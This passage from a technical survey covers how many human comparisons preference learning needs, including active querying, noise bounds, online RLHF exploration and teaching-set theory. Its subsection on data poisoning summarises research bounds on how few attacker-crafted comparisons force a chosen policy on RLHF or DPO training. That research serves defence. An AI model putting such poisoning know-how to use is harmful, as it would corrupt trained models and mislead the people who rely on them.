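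Their algorithm adds items to the ranking in random order. It requests a comparison between a new item and one already in the ranking only if earlier answers and the known features don't already determine the result. With k items in the ranking, the chance that any one comparison is still undetermined is roughly proportional to d/k². The new item has k possible comparisons, so it needs on the order of d/k questions on average. Adding this up over all n items gives a total of order d log n.

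This average treats all possible rankings as equally likely. In the worst case, even two features can require n − 1 comparisons, because some arrangements of items allow a ranking that only n − 1 separate answers can confirm. Jamieson and Nowak tested the algorithm on 100 random items with 1 to 100 features, and it never needed more than twice the minimum. With ten features, it needed at most about 200 comparisons instead of 525.

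Choosing comparisons at random loses nearly all of this advantage. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 items, and a random selection has to include at least ten particular pairs to confirm a ranking based on ten features. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, the learner would need about 4,600 random comparisons to have an even chance of determining the full ranking. It could have worked out most of those answers from the others.

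## Letting the learner choose questions when answers are noisy

When the household sometimes answers wrongly, the number of comparisons the robot needs depends on whether errors are equally likely on every question or more common on close calls. For example, if a person answers wrongly 27% of the time at every volume setting, answers to about 73 well-chosen questions are enough to find the cutoff among 1,000 settings.

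Suppose instead that the person gradually becomes less willing to accept louder settings. They accept the cutoff setting 50% of the time, a setting 100 steps quieter 73% of the time, and a setting 100 steps louder 27% of the time, following a logistic curve. Moving the cutoff by one step changes the chance of any answer by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Finding the cutoff with a typical error of 10 steps takes at least 400 answers, and reducing that error to one step takes at least 40,000, whichever settings the learner asks about.

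### Two kinds of noise

Hopkins and colleagues define two kinds of noise. Under bounded noise, also known as Massart noise, every answer is right with probability at least 1/2 + λ, where λ is a fixed number above zero. Under Tsybakov noise, the chance of a right answer falls toward 1/2 as the two options get closer in reward. The Bradley–Terry model is an example of Tsybakov noise. In this model, if the rewards differ by a small amount g, people choose the better option with probability about 1/2 + g/4.

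Choosing questions still gives a logarithmic saving when the noise is bounded. A question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly yields at least a fixed amount of information, however close the learner is to the answer. Errors therefore multiply the number of judgments needed by a constant, but that number still grows with log(1/ε).

Errors cause more trouble for the method of Kane and colleagues because it deduces some labels from others, so one wrong answer can lead to many wrong labels. Hopkins and colleagues assume that errors are persistent, so repeating a question doesn't help. Their method sorts a sample using many related comparisons, keeps a small set whose labels and order are very likely right, and makes deductions only from that set. It leaves some items unlabeled, but with high probability it labels none wrongly.

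### A minimum from Fisher information

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the tidying robot can't avoid close calls. Suppose it has a rough estimate of the weights w and needs to check one of the nine directions in which the estimate could be off. The best pair for this has a feature difference x of length 1, at right angles to the estimate. If the estimate is right, the household chooses each option half the time. If w tilts toward x by a small angle θ, the reward difference is about Bθ, and the household prefers the first option with probability about 1/2 + Bθ/4.

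After m answers about such pairs, the observed share has a standard error of 1/(2√m), which corresponds to an error of 2/(B√m) in the angle. Because squared errors add, a total error of 0.1 radian allows an error of one third of that in each of the nine directions. With B = 5, this takes 144 answers per direction, or 1,296 in all.

No other choice of pairs does better. Fisher information measures how strongly the probabilities of the answers depend on the weights. One comparison contributes the matrix

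p(1 − p)xxᵀ,

where p is the probability that the household prefers the first option. The entries on its diagonal give the information about each direction, and they add up to p(1 − p) times the squared length of x, which is at most 1/4. By choosing pairs, the robot can decide which directions receive this information, but it can't raise the total above 1/4 per comparison.

By the Cramér–Rao inequality, the variance of an unbiased estimate in any direction is at least 1 divided by the information about that direction. The robot has at most n/4 units of information to divide among d − 1 directions, and the sum of the variances is smallest when it divides them equally. The sum is then 4(d − 1)²/n. Dividing by B² turns this into a squared angle, so a typical error of ε requires

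n ≥ 4(d − 1)² / (B²ε²).

For the robot this is roughly 1,300 comparisons, and with 20 features it is about 5,800. The table shows the minimum for ten features under different kinds of noise.

| Tolerance | No errors | 27% error on every question | Bradley–Terry with B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radian | 33 | 210 | 1,300 |
| 0.05 radian | 42 | 260 | 5,200 |
| 0.01 radian | 63 | 400 | 130,000 |

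The bound assumes that the household's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with fixed weights, and that errors on different questions are independent. The tolerance is a root-mean-square error, and it must be small enough that the error in the angle is proportional to the error in the weights. The robot must also choose pairs without knowing the target.

The Cramér–Rao inequality also requires an unbiased estimate. Without that requirement, a robot that always guesses the same direction would need no comparisons for a household that wants exactly that direction. The van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version, removes the requirement by averaging the error over a smooth distribution of possible households. It also allows each question to depend on earlier answers. The robot's prior knowledge then counts as extra information, but it doesn't help much at this tolerance. If the robot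 already knows each of the nine angles to within about 0.2 radian, the minimum falls by only 36 comparisons.

The limit on the length of x matters more. If the robot can ask about feature differences twice as large, it needs a quarter as many comparisons, provided the household's answers still follow the model. The most informative questions are therefore trade-offs in which a large gain and a large loss nearly cancel, such as much less noise in exchange for a much longer wait.

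### What choosing questions can still save

With random pairs, the robot needed about 2,000 comparisons to reach the same tolerance, so choosing the pairs can save it at most about a third of those comparisons. The saving depends on the reward scale B.

| Reward scale B | Random pairs | Minimum for chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 360 | 81 |

When B = 1, nearly every pair is a close call, so all pairs are about equally informative. When B = 20, the household's answers to most random pairs are predictable, so a robot that looks for near-ties wastes far fewer questions. The actual reduction is smaller than the table shows, because the robot needs a rough estimate of w before it can construct near-ties. Above a B of about 31, the Fisher bound falls below 33, the minimum for reliable answers, so 33 becomes the bound. A household that decisive gives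 mostly reliable answers even when the robot is close to its tolerance.

The robot can save more judgments by choosing its questions when the available data contain few examples of something important. If only one recorded pair in 100 involves breakage, learning the weight on breakage from random pairs takes roughly 100 times as many judgments as learning it from breakage pairs the robot picks. In Zhu and colleagues' furniture example, asking the question about moving furniture 11 times and taking the majority answer would have cut the chance of a wrong conclusion from 27% to about 5%.

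### Asking about unresolved preferences

A learner can also ask fewer questions if it only needs to predict people's choices, without knowing the weights precisely. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) require the learner to predict the preferred option in every pair from a fixed pool.

Suppose the robot is confident that the reward difference is between 1 and 4 for one pair of options, and between −0.2 and 0.3 for another. The first interval is six times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the household's preference is already clear. The second interval includes zero, so the robot should ask about that pair. Two standard methods of choosing questions ignore whether an interval includes zero. G-optimal design chooses questions to shrink the widest interval, and D-optimal design chooses them to shrink the whole region of plausible weights.

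Zhao and Jun take the position of each interval into account by dividing by the size of the reward difference. If λ gives the share of questions spent on each pair, their design solves

ρ* = min over λ of max over x of [xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x / (w·x)²],

where H(λ) is the average Fisher information per question. The numerator, divided by the number of questions, is the variance of the predicted reward difference for pair x. The denominator is the square of the true difference. A pair with a large reward difference can therefore tolerate a large error, and the design gives more questions to pairs whose errors could change the predicted preference. The number of questions needed is roughly ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus some other terms.

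In one example, each of d pairs tests a single feature. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number a. A method that uses only widths divides its questions almost evenly among the pairs and needs on the order of d/a² questions. A method that also uses positions soon stops testing the pairs with clear preferences and needs on the order of d + 1/a². With ten features and a = 0.1, the first method needs 1,000 questions and the second 110, ignoring constants. If all ten weights were 0.1, the advantage would disappear because no preference would be clear.

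The robot doesn't know w, so it can't compute the ideal shares in advance. The full algorithm approximates them in stages:

1. The learner asks a first set of questions, using G-optimal design, to get a rough estimate of w.
2. It computes the best shares for the unresolved pairs and asks another set of questions.
3. It drops every pair whose estimated reward difference is clearly above or below zero, halves the error it will tolerate, and returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.
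4. It asks all the questions from steps 2 and 3 again and fits the final weights to the new answers.

The last step is needed because the confidence formula is valid only if the learner chose the questions without using the answers it is fitting.

Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. To be reliable for every possible household, a learner must be able to tell the true weights from any others that would reverse at least one preference. The number of answers this takes depends on how much the answer probabilities differ between the two sets of weights. They also show that ρ* is at most 1/(8κ) times the corresponding measure of difficulty, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) for the most one-sided pair. This factor is about 19 if reward differences reach 5 and about 2,800 if they reach 10.

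The near-match covers only the leading term of the upper bound. For 1,000 pairs, ten features, reward differences up to 5 and a 5% failure probability, the formula for step 1 alone requires about 140 million questions. The guarantee helps explain how to distribute the questions, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many are needed. In experiments on synthetic data, the researchers replaced step 1 with five questions per feature.

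They also propose a simpler rule, which is to ask about the pair whose interval half-width most exceeds the size of its estimated reward difference. That excess is how much the half-width would have to shrink before the interval excluded zero. The rule needs no optimization over shares and no advance knowledge of κ.

The household may not need a learner that predicts every preference. If two behaviors differ in reward by 0.1, being 95% sure which is better takes about 1,100 answers, but choosing the worse one lowers the reward by only 0.1. A learner that only needs to behave well can leave many such pairs unresolved.

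### Trading questions against mistakes

A system that learns while people use it has to decide at each step whether a question is worth asking. Theorists measure the effect of its mistakes by regret, the total reward it loses compared with always acting optimally.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study a learner that receives a prompt in each round, proposes two responses, and may ask which one people prefer. It asks only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold. Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward between the best response and any worse one, across all prompts. With a suitable threshold, apart from logarithmic factors, the learner needs at most

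d²/Δ² questions and has regret of at most d²/Δ,

however many rounds it runs. With ten features and Δ = 0.5, leaving out constants, this is 400 questions and a regret of 200. If Δ = 0.05, the number of questions rises to 40,000 and the regret to 2,000.

The learner can eventually stop asking because each answer reduces its uncertainty about similar pairs. With d features, its uncertainty can exceed a threshold Γ only about d/Γ² times. Setting Γ in proportion to Δ/√d therefore limits the number of questions to about d²/Δ². If the threshold is zero, the learner asks in every round, and its regret over T rounds is of order d√T.

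Both formulas treat the slope of the logistic curve as a constant, so they don't show their dependence on the reward scale. They also require a clear gap, Δ, between the best response and all others. For a language model, two responses may differ by a single word, which could make Δ extremely small.

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) drops the requirement of a gap and allows tasks with many steps. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions. Before asking about two runs, it draws pairs of reward functions from this distribution and calculates how much the two functions in a pair disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the runs. It asks only if this average exceeds a threshold. For any s between 0 and 1/2, a suitable threshold gives regret of order T^(1−s) and a number of questions of order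 T^(2s), where T is the number of rounds. The table gives both quantities for a million rounds, leaving out all other factors.

| s | Questions | Total reward lost | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.032 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Cutting the average loss by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many questions. An earlier lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. This is consistent with the fixed number of questions that Ji and colleagues found, because their result fixes the gap in advance, while a lower bound of this kind can use a different hard problem for each number of rounds, with gaps that shrink as the number of rounds grows.

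The exchange rate is optimal only in how it depends on T. The full bound on questions also contains d⁴ and, under the Bradley–Terry model, a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a five-step task with ten features, B = 5 and a threshold of 0.1, the bound is about 31 billion questions, ignoring constant factors. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the bound's dependence on quantities other than T may be far from optimal.

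### Choosing what to compare against

In online RLHF, developers collect new comparisons while they train the policy, so people can judge responses that the starting model rarely produced. Each question asks people to compare two responses, and the choice of the second one can greatly affect how many comparisons are needed.

Suppose two good responses have rewards of 8 and 10, and the starting model usually produces a poor response with a reward of 0. People prefer the first good response to the poor one 99.97% of the time and the second 99.995% of the time. Distinguishing these rates takes thousands of comparisons. If people compare the two good responses directly, they choose the better one 88% of the time, so a handful of answers is usually enough to identify it.

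Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify this effect as the source of a weakness in earlier guarantees. Converting an error in a predicted preference probability into an error in reward requires dividing by the slope of the logistic curve. When one response is better by R, the slope is about exp(−R), so the error in reward can be about exp(R) times as large. Earlier bounds for online RLHF therefore grew exponentially with R_max, the range of possible rewards. A larger reward scale reduced the minimum number of comparisons for the tidying robot, but only because the robot could construct near-ties.

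The solution of Chen and colleagues is to improve the opponent gradually. In the first stage, the learner compares its responses with those of the starting model until it finds a policy that reliably beats them. That policy becomes the opponent in the second stage, and so on. Even against a weak opponent, each stage raises the reward by at least a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough to produce a strong one. Good responses then win by small enough margins for the comparisons to be informative. The learner also explores by favoring reward functions under which its policy would win more comparisons, instead of ones that promise higher rewards. The total number of comparisons is of order

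d · R_max⁷ / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of candidate reward functions.

Doubling R_max from 10 to 20 multiplies this bound by 128, but it multiplies exp(R_max) by about 22,000. Ignoring constants, however, R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) when R_max is between about 1.2 and 21.5, so the bound is an improvement only for very large ranges. The main proof also assumes that the probability of each preference is a weighted sum of d features. A Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward generally doesn't satisfy this assumption, though the researchers extend the result to other classes of preferences.

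Deliberate exploration can also go wrong. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines methods based on optimism, which assume that uncertain options are as good as the data allow. This works well in ordinary reinforcement learning because trying an uncertain option reveals its reward. But a comparison reveals only the difference in reward between two options, which may not be the difference the learner needs to know.

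In the first example, response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. An optimistic method called VPO measures each response against a fixed baseline that usually picks A. If the first comparison doesn't include A, there is no data on how B and C compare with it. Because VPO is optimistic, it then estimates that at least one of them is much better than A, so its policy almost never produces A. People keep comparing B and C, which reveals nothing about how either differs from A.

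Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO's policy stays at least 0.5 units below the best achievable value for exp(r/β)/2 rounds. Here r is the range of rewards and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With r = 1 and β = 0.05, that is about 240 million rounds.

Two similar methods, XPO and SELM, draw the second response from the starting model, which creates the opposite problem. In the second example, the starting model almost always produces a poor response. Two other responses are much better, and their rewards differ by 2. Both nearly always beat the poor one, so the learner may take a very long time to find out which of them is better.

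Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and they update the baseline in each round. Wu and Sun also compare the two most recent policies, partly because two responses from a single policy become more alike as it settles on an answer. With this change, Li and Yan prove regret of order

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

and the other factors grow only polynomially. To reach an average loss of ε, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε^(2+β) rounds, which is close to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak. They conjecture that this slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential factor. The result of Chen and colleagues doesn't refute the conjecture, because they let the penalty shrink toward zero as data accumulate and measure only the reward.

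The new guarantee covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and its bound grows at least as fast as the square of the number of responses. A language model can produce far too many responses for the bound to be useful, so the work mainly shows which comparisons to avoid.

### Why some guarantees grow only as 1/ε

With a strong enough penalty, a learner may not need to explore deliberately at all. In the online method of Wu and colleagues, people compare one response from the current policy with one from the starting model. The learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and uses the best penalized policy for that function in the next round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

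exp(η) · D · log(MT/δ),

where η = 1/β, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and D measures how often a new comparison can surprise a learner that has already fitted the earlier ones.

Because the penalty limits how far any response's probability can fall, no response that the starting model produces can disappear from the data. The total loss grows only with log T, so reaching an average loss of ε takes about 1/ε rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. But the exponential factor that Li and Yan found in VPO's failures also weakens this guarantee. With β = 0.05, η is 20 and exp(η) is about 485 million.

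A rate of 1/ε is compatible with the Fisher bound, which grows as 1/ε², because ε measures different things in the two results. In the Fisher bound, ε is an error in the weights, while Wu and colleagues use it for a loss in value. When a policy changes smoothly with the estimated reward, a small error in the estimate causes a loss proportional to the square of that error.

For example, suppose the robot can adjust all ten features freely, as long as each behavior's feature vector has length at most 0.5. Its best behavior points in the direction of w and earns 2.5 units of reward. If its estimate is off by an angle θ, it earns 2.5 cos θ, so it loses about 1.25θ². An error of 0.1 radian costs only 0.0125 units. Halving the error in the angle takes four times as many comparisons, but it also cuts the loss to a quarter. Halving the loss therefore takes only twice as many comparisons. In terms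 of a loss v, the Fisher bound for the robot becomes

n ≥ 16 / v,

which is again about 1,300 comparisons at v = 0.0125.

The penalty in RLHF produces the same smoothness. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, their rewards differ by 1, and η = 1. The best penalized policy then picks the better response 73% of the time. If the learner overestimates the difference by 0.1, its policy picks the better response 75% of the time, and its penalized value is about 0.001 lower. With an overestimate of 0.05, the loss is about a quarter as large.

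Without the penalty, a policy that must pick one option from a list can change abruptly. If two routines differ in reward by 0.1, an error slightly larger than that can make the robot choose the worse one and lose 0.1 units of reward. Because the loss can be about as large as the error, the number of comparisons needed to keep the loss in value below ε also grows as 1/ε² in the worst case.

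## Letting a teacher choose the examples

If the household knew its ten weights, it could choose the comparisons itself. Ten comparisons would fix the direction of the weights to within 0.1 radian or any smaller tolerance, as long as the robot can rely on every answer. A robot that chooses its own questions needs at least 33 answers at 0.1 radian, and more at a smaller tolerance. In some problems, though, even a perfect teacher has to go through every item.

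### Teaching sets

A teaching set for a target is a set of labeled examples that fits the target and no other member of the hypothesis class. Goldman and Kearns and, separately, Shinohara and Miyano introduced the idea in the 1990s. The teaching dimension of a class C depends on its hardest target:

TD(C) = max over targets c in C of the size of the smallest teaching set for c.

For cutoffs among 1,000 volume settings, the teaching dimension is 2, because the teacher can show the loudest acceptable setting and the next one up. This works only if there is a next setting. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues point out in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) that if the cutoff can be any rational number, no finite set of examples singles it out. No matter how close the two nearest examples are, another cutoff fits between them. If the learner may be off by a small amount, two examples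 are enough.

Moran and colleagues also describe a simple class that is as hard to teach as any class can be. Suppose a home contains 1,000 objects, at most one of which is fragile. If a vase is fragile, the household can show it to the robot, and that one example rules out every alternative. If nothing is fragile, each example rules out only the object shown, so the household has to show all 1,000. The teaching dimension is therefore 1,000, although the average over the 1,001 possible targets is only about 2.

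To be certain of the target, a learner that chooses its own questions needs at least as many answers as there are items in the smallest teaching set. Once it is certain, the answers rule out every alternative, so the items it asked about form a teaching set. This is why choosing questions didn't help with the 1,000 recorded pairs of cleaning runs, where the household might prefer the first run in every pair. Even a household that knew its weights would have to show all 1,000 pairs to prove that there is no exception.

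### Ten comparisons for the tidying robot

With fewer than ten comparisons, the household can't fix the direction of its ten weights. Each comparison involves a feature difference x, and a reliable answer shows whether w·x is positive. Nine vectors can't span ten dimensions, so after nine comparisons some nonzero vector z is at right angles to every x. For any number t,

(w + tz)·x = w·x,

so the weights w + tz give the same answers as w. These weights form a whole line, and as t runs from large negative to large positive values, their direction turns through almost 180 degrees. Whatever direction the robot settles on, some direction that fits all the answers is about 90 degrees away from it or more.

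Ten comparisons are enough if the household can build any pair it likes. Let ŵ be the vector of length 1 in the direction of w. The directions at right angles to ŵ form a nine-dimensional space. In that space, the household takes the ten corners of a regular simplex, the shape that corresponds to an equilateral triangle in two dimensions and a regular tetrahedron in three. Let u₁ to u₁₀ be the vectors of length 1 from the center of the simplex to its corners. The household builds ten pairs with feature differences

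xᵢ = ηŵ + uᵢ,

scaled to length 1, where η is a small positive number. In every pair the first option is slightly better, because ŵ·xᵢ is positive.

Now take any weight vector v that fits all ten answers. It has a part aŵ along ŵ and a part p at right angles to it, and each answer requires

aη + p·uᵢ ≥ 0.

The ten vectors uᵢ sum to zero, so adding up the ten conditions shows that a isn't negative. Whichever way p points, some corner of the simplex lies far enough the other way that p·uᵢ ≤ −|p|/9. Therefore |p| is at most 9aη, and the angle θ between v and the true direction satisfies

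tan θ ≤ 9η.

With η = 0.011, every direction that fits the answers is within 0.1 radian of the true one. With η = 0.0011, ten other pairs bring the error below 0.01 radian. The same proof works for any number of features d, with d comparisons instead of ten and d − 1 in place of 9. For three features, the three comparisons enclose the true direction in a narrow three-sided cone.

If the household can also say that two behaviors are equally good, ten answers are enough to determine the direction exactly. Nine ties on independent feature differences leave only w and its opposite, and one ordinary comparison shows which is correct.

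### Where the information comes from

The minimum of 33 comes from counting the patterns that the answers can form. In the ten comparisons above, the first option always wins, so all the information is in the choice of pairs. The household needs at least 7.8 billion different sets of pairs to choose from to be able to lead the robot to any of 7.8 billion conclusions. That choice takes 33 bits, or 3.3 bits per pair. Ten numbers describe the feature difference in each pair, and they can carry far more than 3.3 bits. A robot that picks its own pairs learns nothing from the choice.

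The options in each of the ten pairs are also very close, differing in reward by only 0.055 when B = 5 and η = 0.011. A household that judged the pairs under the Bradley–Terry model would prefer the better option 51.4% of the time and would answer all ten correctly with a probability of about 0.13%. So the household has to work out the answers from its weights instead of judging each pair directly.

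### Ruling out prearranged codes

Since the choice of examples can carry so much information, the household and the robot could agree on a code. For instance, they might decide in advance that the feature difference in the first pair will point exactly along w. The robot could then learn the direction of w from a single comparison. But the household would just be communicating its weights through the code, so the count of one would not measure how informative comparisons are.

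Teaching sets prevent this by requiring the examples to rule out every alternative. Goldman and Mathias proposed a looser rule. A learner that has settled on a hypothesis must keep it when given further examples that fit it, as *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains.

The code above breaks this rule. Suppose two possible directions are 60 degrees apart. Because that angle is less than 90 degrees, the pair that stands for each direction also fits the other. If the household shows both pairs, the rule requires the robot to stay with both directions, which is impossible. A scheme obeys the rule only if no two targets fit each other's examples. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) introduced the non-clashing teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples possible under this condition.

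Mansouri and colleagues illustrate the differences with a class of ten rules for labeling five items. Its ordinary teaching dimension is 3 and its non-clashing teaching dimension is 2. They also study teachers who present examples one at a time and see the learner's guess after each. If the learner's next guess may depend on its current guess and the remaining possibilities, one example is enough to teach any of the ten rules.

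Five items with two possible labels make ten labeled examples, and in this scheme each example stands for a different rule. No code could be more compact, yet the scheme satisfies the definition of collusion-free teaching that Mansouri and colleagues propose for sequences. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand collusion well when examples arrive one at a time. Needing very few examples in such models is therefore weak evidence that teaching is easy.

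### Learners that expect a helpful teacher

In the home with 1,000 objects, a robot that expects the household to show it anything fragile could infer from the household's silence that nothing is fragile.

The recursive teaching dimension measures how many examples are needed when the learner reasons in this way. Its calculation removes targets from the class in stages:

1. Find the targets with the smallest teaching sets.
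2. Remove them from the class.
3. Repeat with the remaining targets, which now have fewer alternatives to rule out, until none is left.

The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set needed at any stage. In the example, each of the 1,000 targets with one fragile object needs one example. Once those are removed, only "nothing is fragile" is left, and it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 1,000.

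For a finite class, this is equivalent to giving the learner an order of preference among the hypotheses and having it choose the most preferred one that fits the examples. The teacher has to know this order. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* also considers teaching with positive examples only, which resembles how an online shop learns a customer's preferences from what the customer does there. Positive examples are enough for the fragile objects, since the household either shows one or shows nothing.

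Drawing conclusions from what a teacher leaves out is risky if the teacher is careless. If a household forgets to mention a vase, a robot that reasons this way will treat the vase as sturdy, while one that waits for a full teaching set will still be unsure.

### Teaching and the VC dimension

The ordinary teaching dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension, which is only 1 for the class of fragile objects. The recursive teaching dimension is more closely related to it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, prove that for every finite class with VC dimension V, it is at most

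39.3752V² − 3.6330V.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of items or hypotheses, but its constants are loose. For V = 1 it allows 35 examples, though an earlier proof shows that one is enough, and for V = 10 it allows about 3,900.

The proof limits how many different labelings the class allows on any x items, and increases x one step at a time. Each step adds at most a constant times x examples to the teaching set. After about 4.7V steps, the limit holds for every class with VC dimension V, so the total is at most of order V². A linear bound would follow if each step added only a constant number of examples.

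Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the recursive teaching dimension is bounded by a linear function of the VC dimension, and nobody has settled the question. Several results are consistent with such a bound. The two dimensions are equal for a family of classes that includes arrangements of half-spaces, and *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) presents a bound for half-spaces defined on graphs as further support. According to Hu and colleagues, the recursive teaching dimension of a large randomly chosen class is almost always smaller than its VC dimension. The highest known ratio of recursive teaching dimension to VC dimension is 5/3, in classes that researchers found with the help of automated solvers, and combining such classes doesn't raise it.

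The main method of proof, in its current form, may not be able to settle the question. It builds a teaching set greedily, adding at each step the k labeled examples that leave the fewest alternatives. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) gives classes for which this method produces large teaching sets when k is 1, and other classes for which it does so when k is up to a small fraction of the VC dimension. All these classes also have small teaching sets that the greedy method misses, so they are evidence against the method but not against a linear bound.

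A related question about compression is how few items someone can keep from a long labeled list and still recover all the labels with a fixed procedure. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that O(V² log² V) items and O(V log² V) extra bits are enough for every class. An AI system running on Gemini 4 found the proof. The previous general bound grew exponentially with V, and whether O(V) items are enough is still unknown.

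Only O(V log V) of the items kept in a compressed message need labels, so the message could contain very few human judgments. But compression doesn't reduce the number of judgments people have to make, because choosing which items to keep requires all the labels. Similarly, someone must know the target before a teacher can find a small set of examples for it.

### Choosing demonstrations

A teacher can also show the robot what to do. Each alternative to the demonstrated action then gives one half-space that contains the true weights. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) studied how to pick the fewest demonstrations that teach a policy.

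Some demonstrations are much more informative than others. In one example, a robot crosses a small grid of white and grey cells to reach a goal. One route stays on white cells, which shows that grey is no better than white, because otherwise the robot would have gone through the grey cell. But the two colors could still be equally bad. A route that detours around the grey cell shows that grey is worse. In this six-cell grid, one demonstration from the right starting point narrows down the weights as much as the complete policy does.

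Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, treats the choice of demonstrations as a covering problem:

1. Compute the best policy for the true weights.
2. List the half-spaces that define all the weights for which this policy is best.
3. Remove the half-spaces that follow from the others.
4. Work out which of the remaining half-spaces each possible demonstration would establish.
5. Repeatedly pick the demonstration that establishes the most new half-spaces, until none is left.

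If the demonstrations contain no errors, this greedy choice establishes at least 63% (1 − 1/e) as many half-spaces as the best possible set of the same size.

An earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of the region of possible weights. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the true weights must lie on a flat surface, which has no volume. The algorithm then stops, even though the weights may still be largely unknown. Brown and Niekum compared the two methods in 20 random grid worlds with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action.

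| Method | Actions shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 19% | 2.9 hours |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The volume method seems to need fewer demonstrations, but only because it stops before it has taught the policy.

Brown and Niekum also used their algorithm as a benchmark for robots that choose which states to request demonstrations from. They tested these robots in 100 random worlds with ten features. Robots that asked about the state where they were least sure what to do ended up doing no better than robots that asked at random. Robots that asked about the state where their current policy risked the largest loss came close to the benchmark. The algorithm's greedy cover can be larger than the smallest one, so the benchmark only approximates the true minimum.

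Brown and Niekum then built a learner designed for demonstrations chosen by a good teacher. It scores each reward function by how well it explains the demonstrated actions and how closely the demonstrations match what a good teacher would have shown for it. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, this learner needed fewer well-chosen demonstrations than a standard one. A setting controls how strongly it relies on the teacher, and a high value could mislead it if the demonstrations weren't well chosen.

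### Forcing a policy on RLHF and DPO

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, give bounds on how many comparisons it takes to force a chosen policy on a model trained with RLHF or DPO. They study this as an attack, in which an attacker adds comparisons to the training data to produce unwanted behavior. The bounds assume that the attacker knows everything about the learner, can build pairs with any feature difference, and can choose the labels.

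The learner fits its weights by maximum likelihood, with a penalty of λ/2 times their squared length. The bounds below apply when the data contain no other comparisons, and they leave out rounding.

| Learner | Comparisons that force the policy |
|---|---|
| RLHF without a penalty for drifting | At most m²λSA / (0.278s²) |
| RLHF with a penalty for drifting | At most λ‖w‖² / 0.278 |
| DPO | λ(D − √τ)² / 0.278, as an upper and a lower bound |

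In the first row, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the margin by which the chosen policy must beat the others, and s measures how distinct the policies' features are. In the second, w is a weight vector that makes the chosen policy the best. In the third, D is the distance between the chosen policy's parameters and the starting model's, and τ is a tolerance that differs between the upper and lower bounds.

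For weights of length 5, like the tidying robot's, the second bound is 90 comparisons at λ = 1, 9 at λ = 0.1 and 1 at λ = 0.01. Fewer than ten comparisons can be enough to teach ten weights because they don't have to rule out every alternative. The penalty makes the learner prefer small weights, which settles whatever the comparisons leave open. This preference works like a prearranged code, except that it is a normal part of training.

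If the data already contain n other comparisons, the upper bounds grow roughly in proportion to n. For RLHF on single-step tasks with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, each existing comparison adds about 36 to the bound when the weights have length 5. An upper bound only guarantees that this many comparisons are enough, so it doesn't show that large datasets are hard to poison. For DPO, the lower bound falls by n and soon reaches zero. The bounds suggest that DPO is harder to move than RLHF when the chosen policy is far from the starting model.

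### What the teacher must know about the learner

A teacher who misjudges the learner can teach the wrong thing even with perfect demonstrations. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which stars are worth 1 and plus signs 0.9, so the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But the learner avoids certain green objects, so it can't fully copy a teacher who demonstrates this policy. It chooses the allowed policy closest to the demonstrations. That policy earns less than another one it could have learned. A teacher who knew about the restriction would have demonstrated something else.

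A teacher that doesn't know the learner's restrictions and gets no feedback generally can't do better than ignoring them. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore have the teacher observe the learner after each round and adapt.

A robot that chooses its own pairs gains at most one bit per question on average, while a teacher who knows the true weights can always gain at least one. The teacher can take any cut through the true weights and tilt it slightly so that they fall in the smaller part of the remaining region, which lets the learner discard the larger part.

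In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, such a teacher needed about eight comparisons for ten features, fewer than the ten that the proof requires. But the simulations used a looser target, an average cosine of 0.8 between the possible weights and the true ones. Eight comparisons can meet that target even if some of the possible weights still point in very different directions from the true ones.

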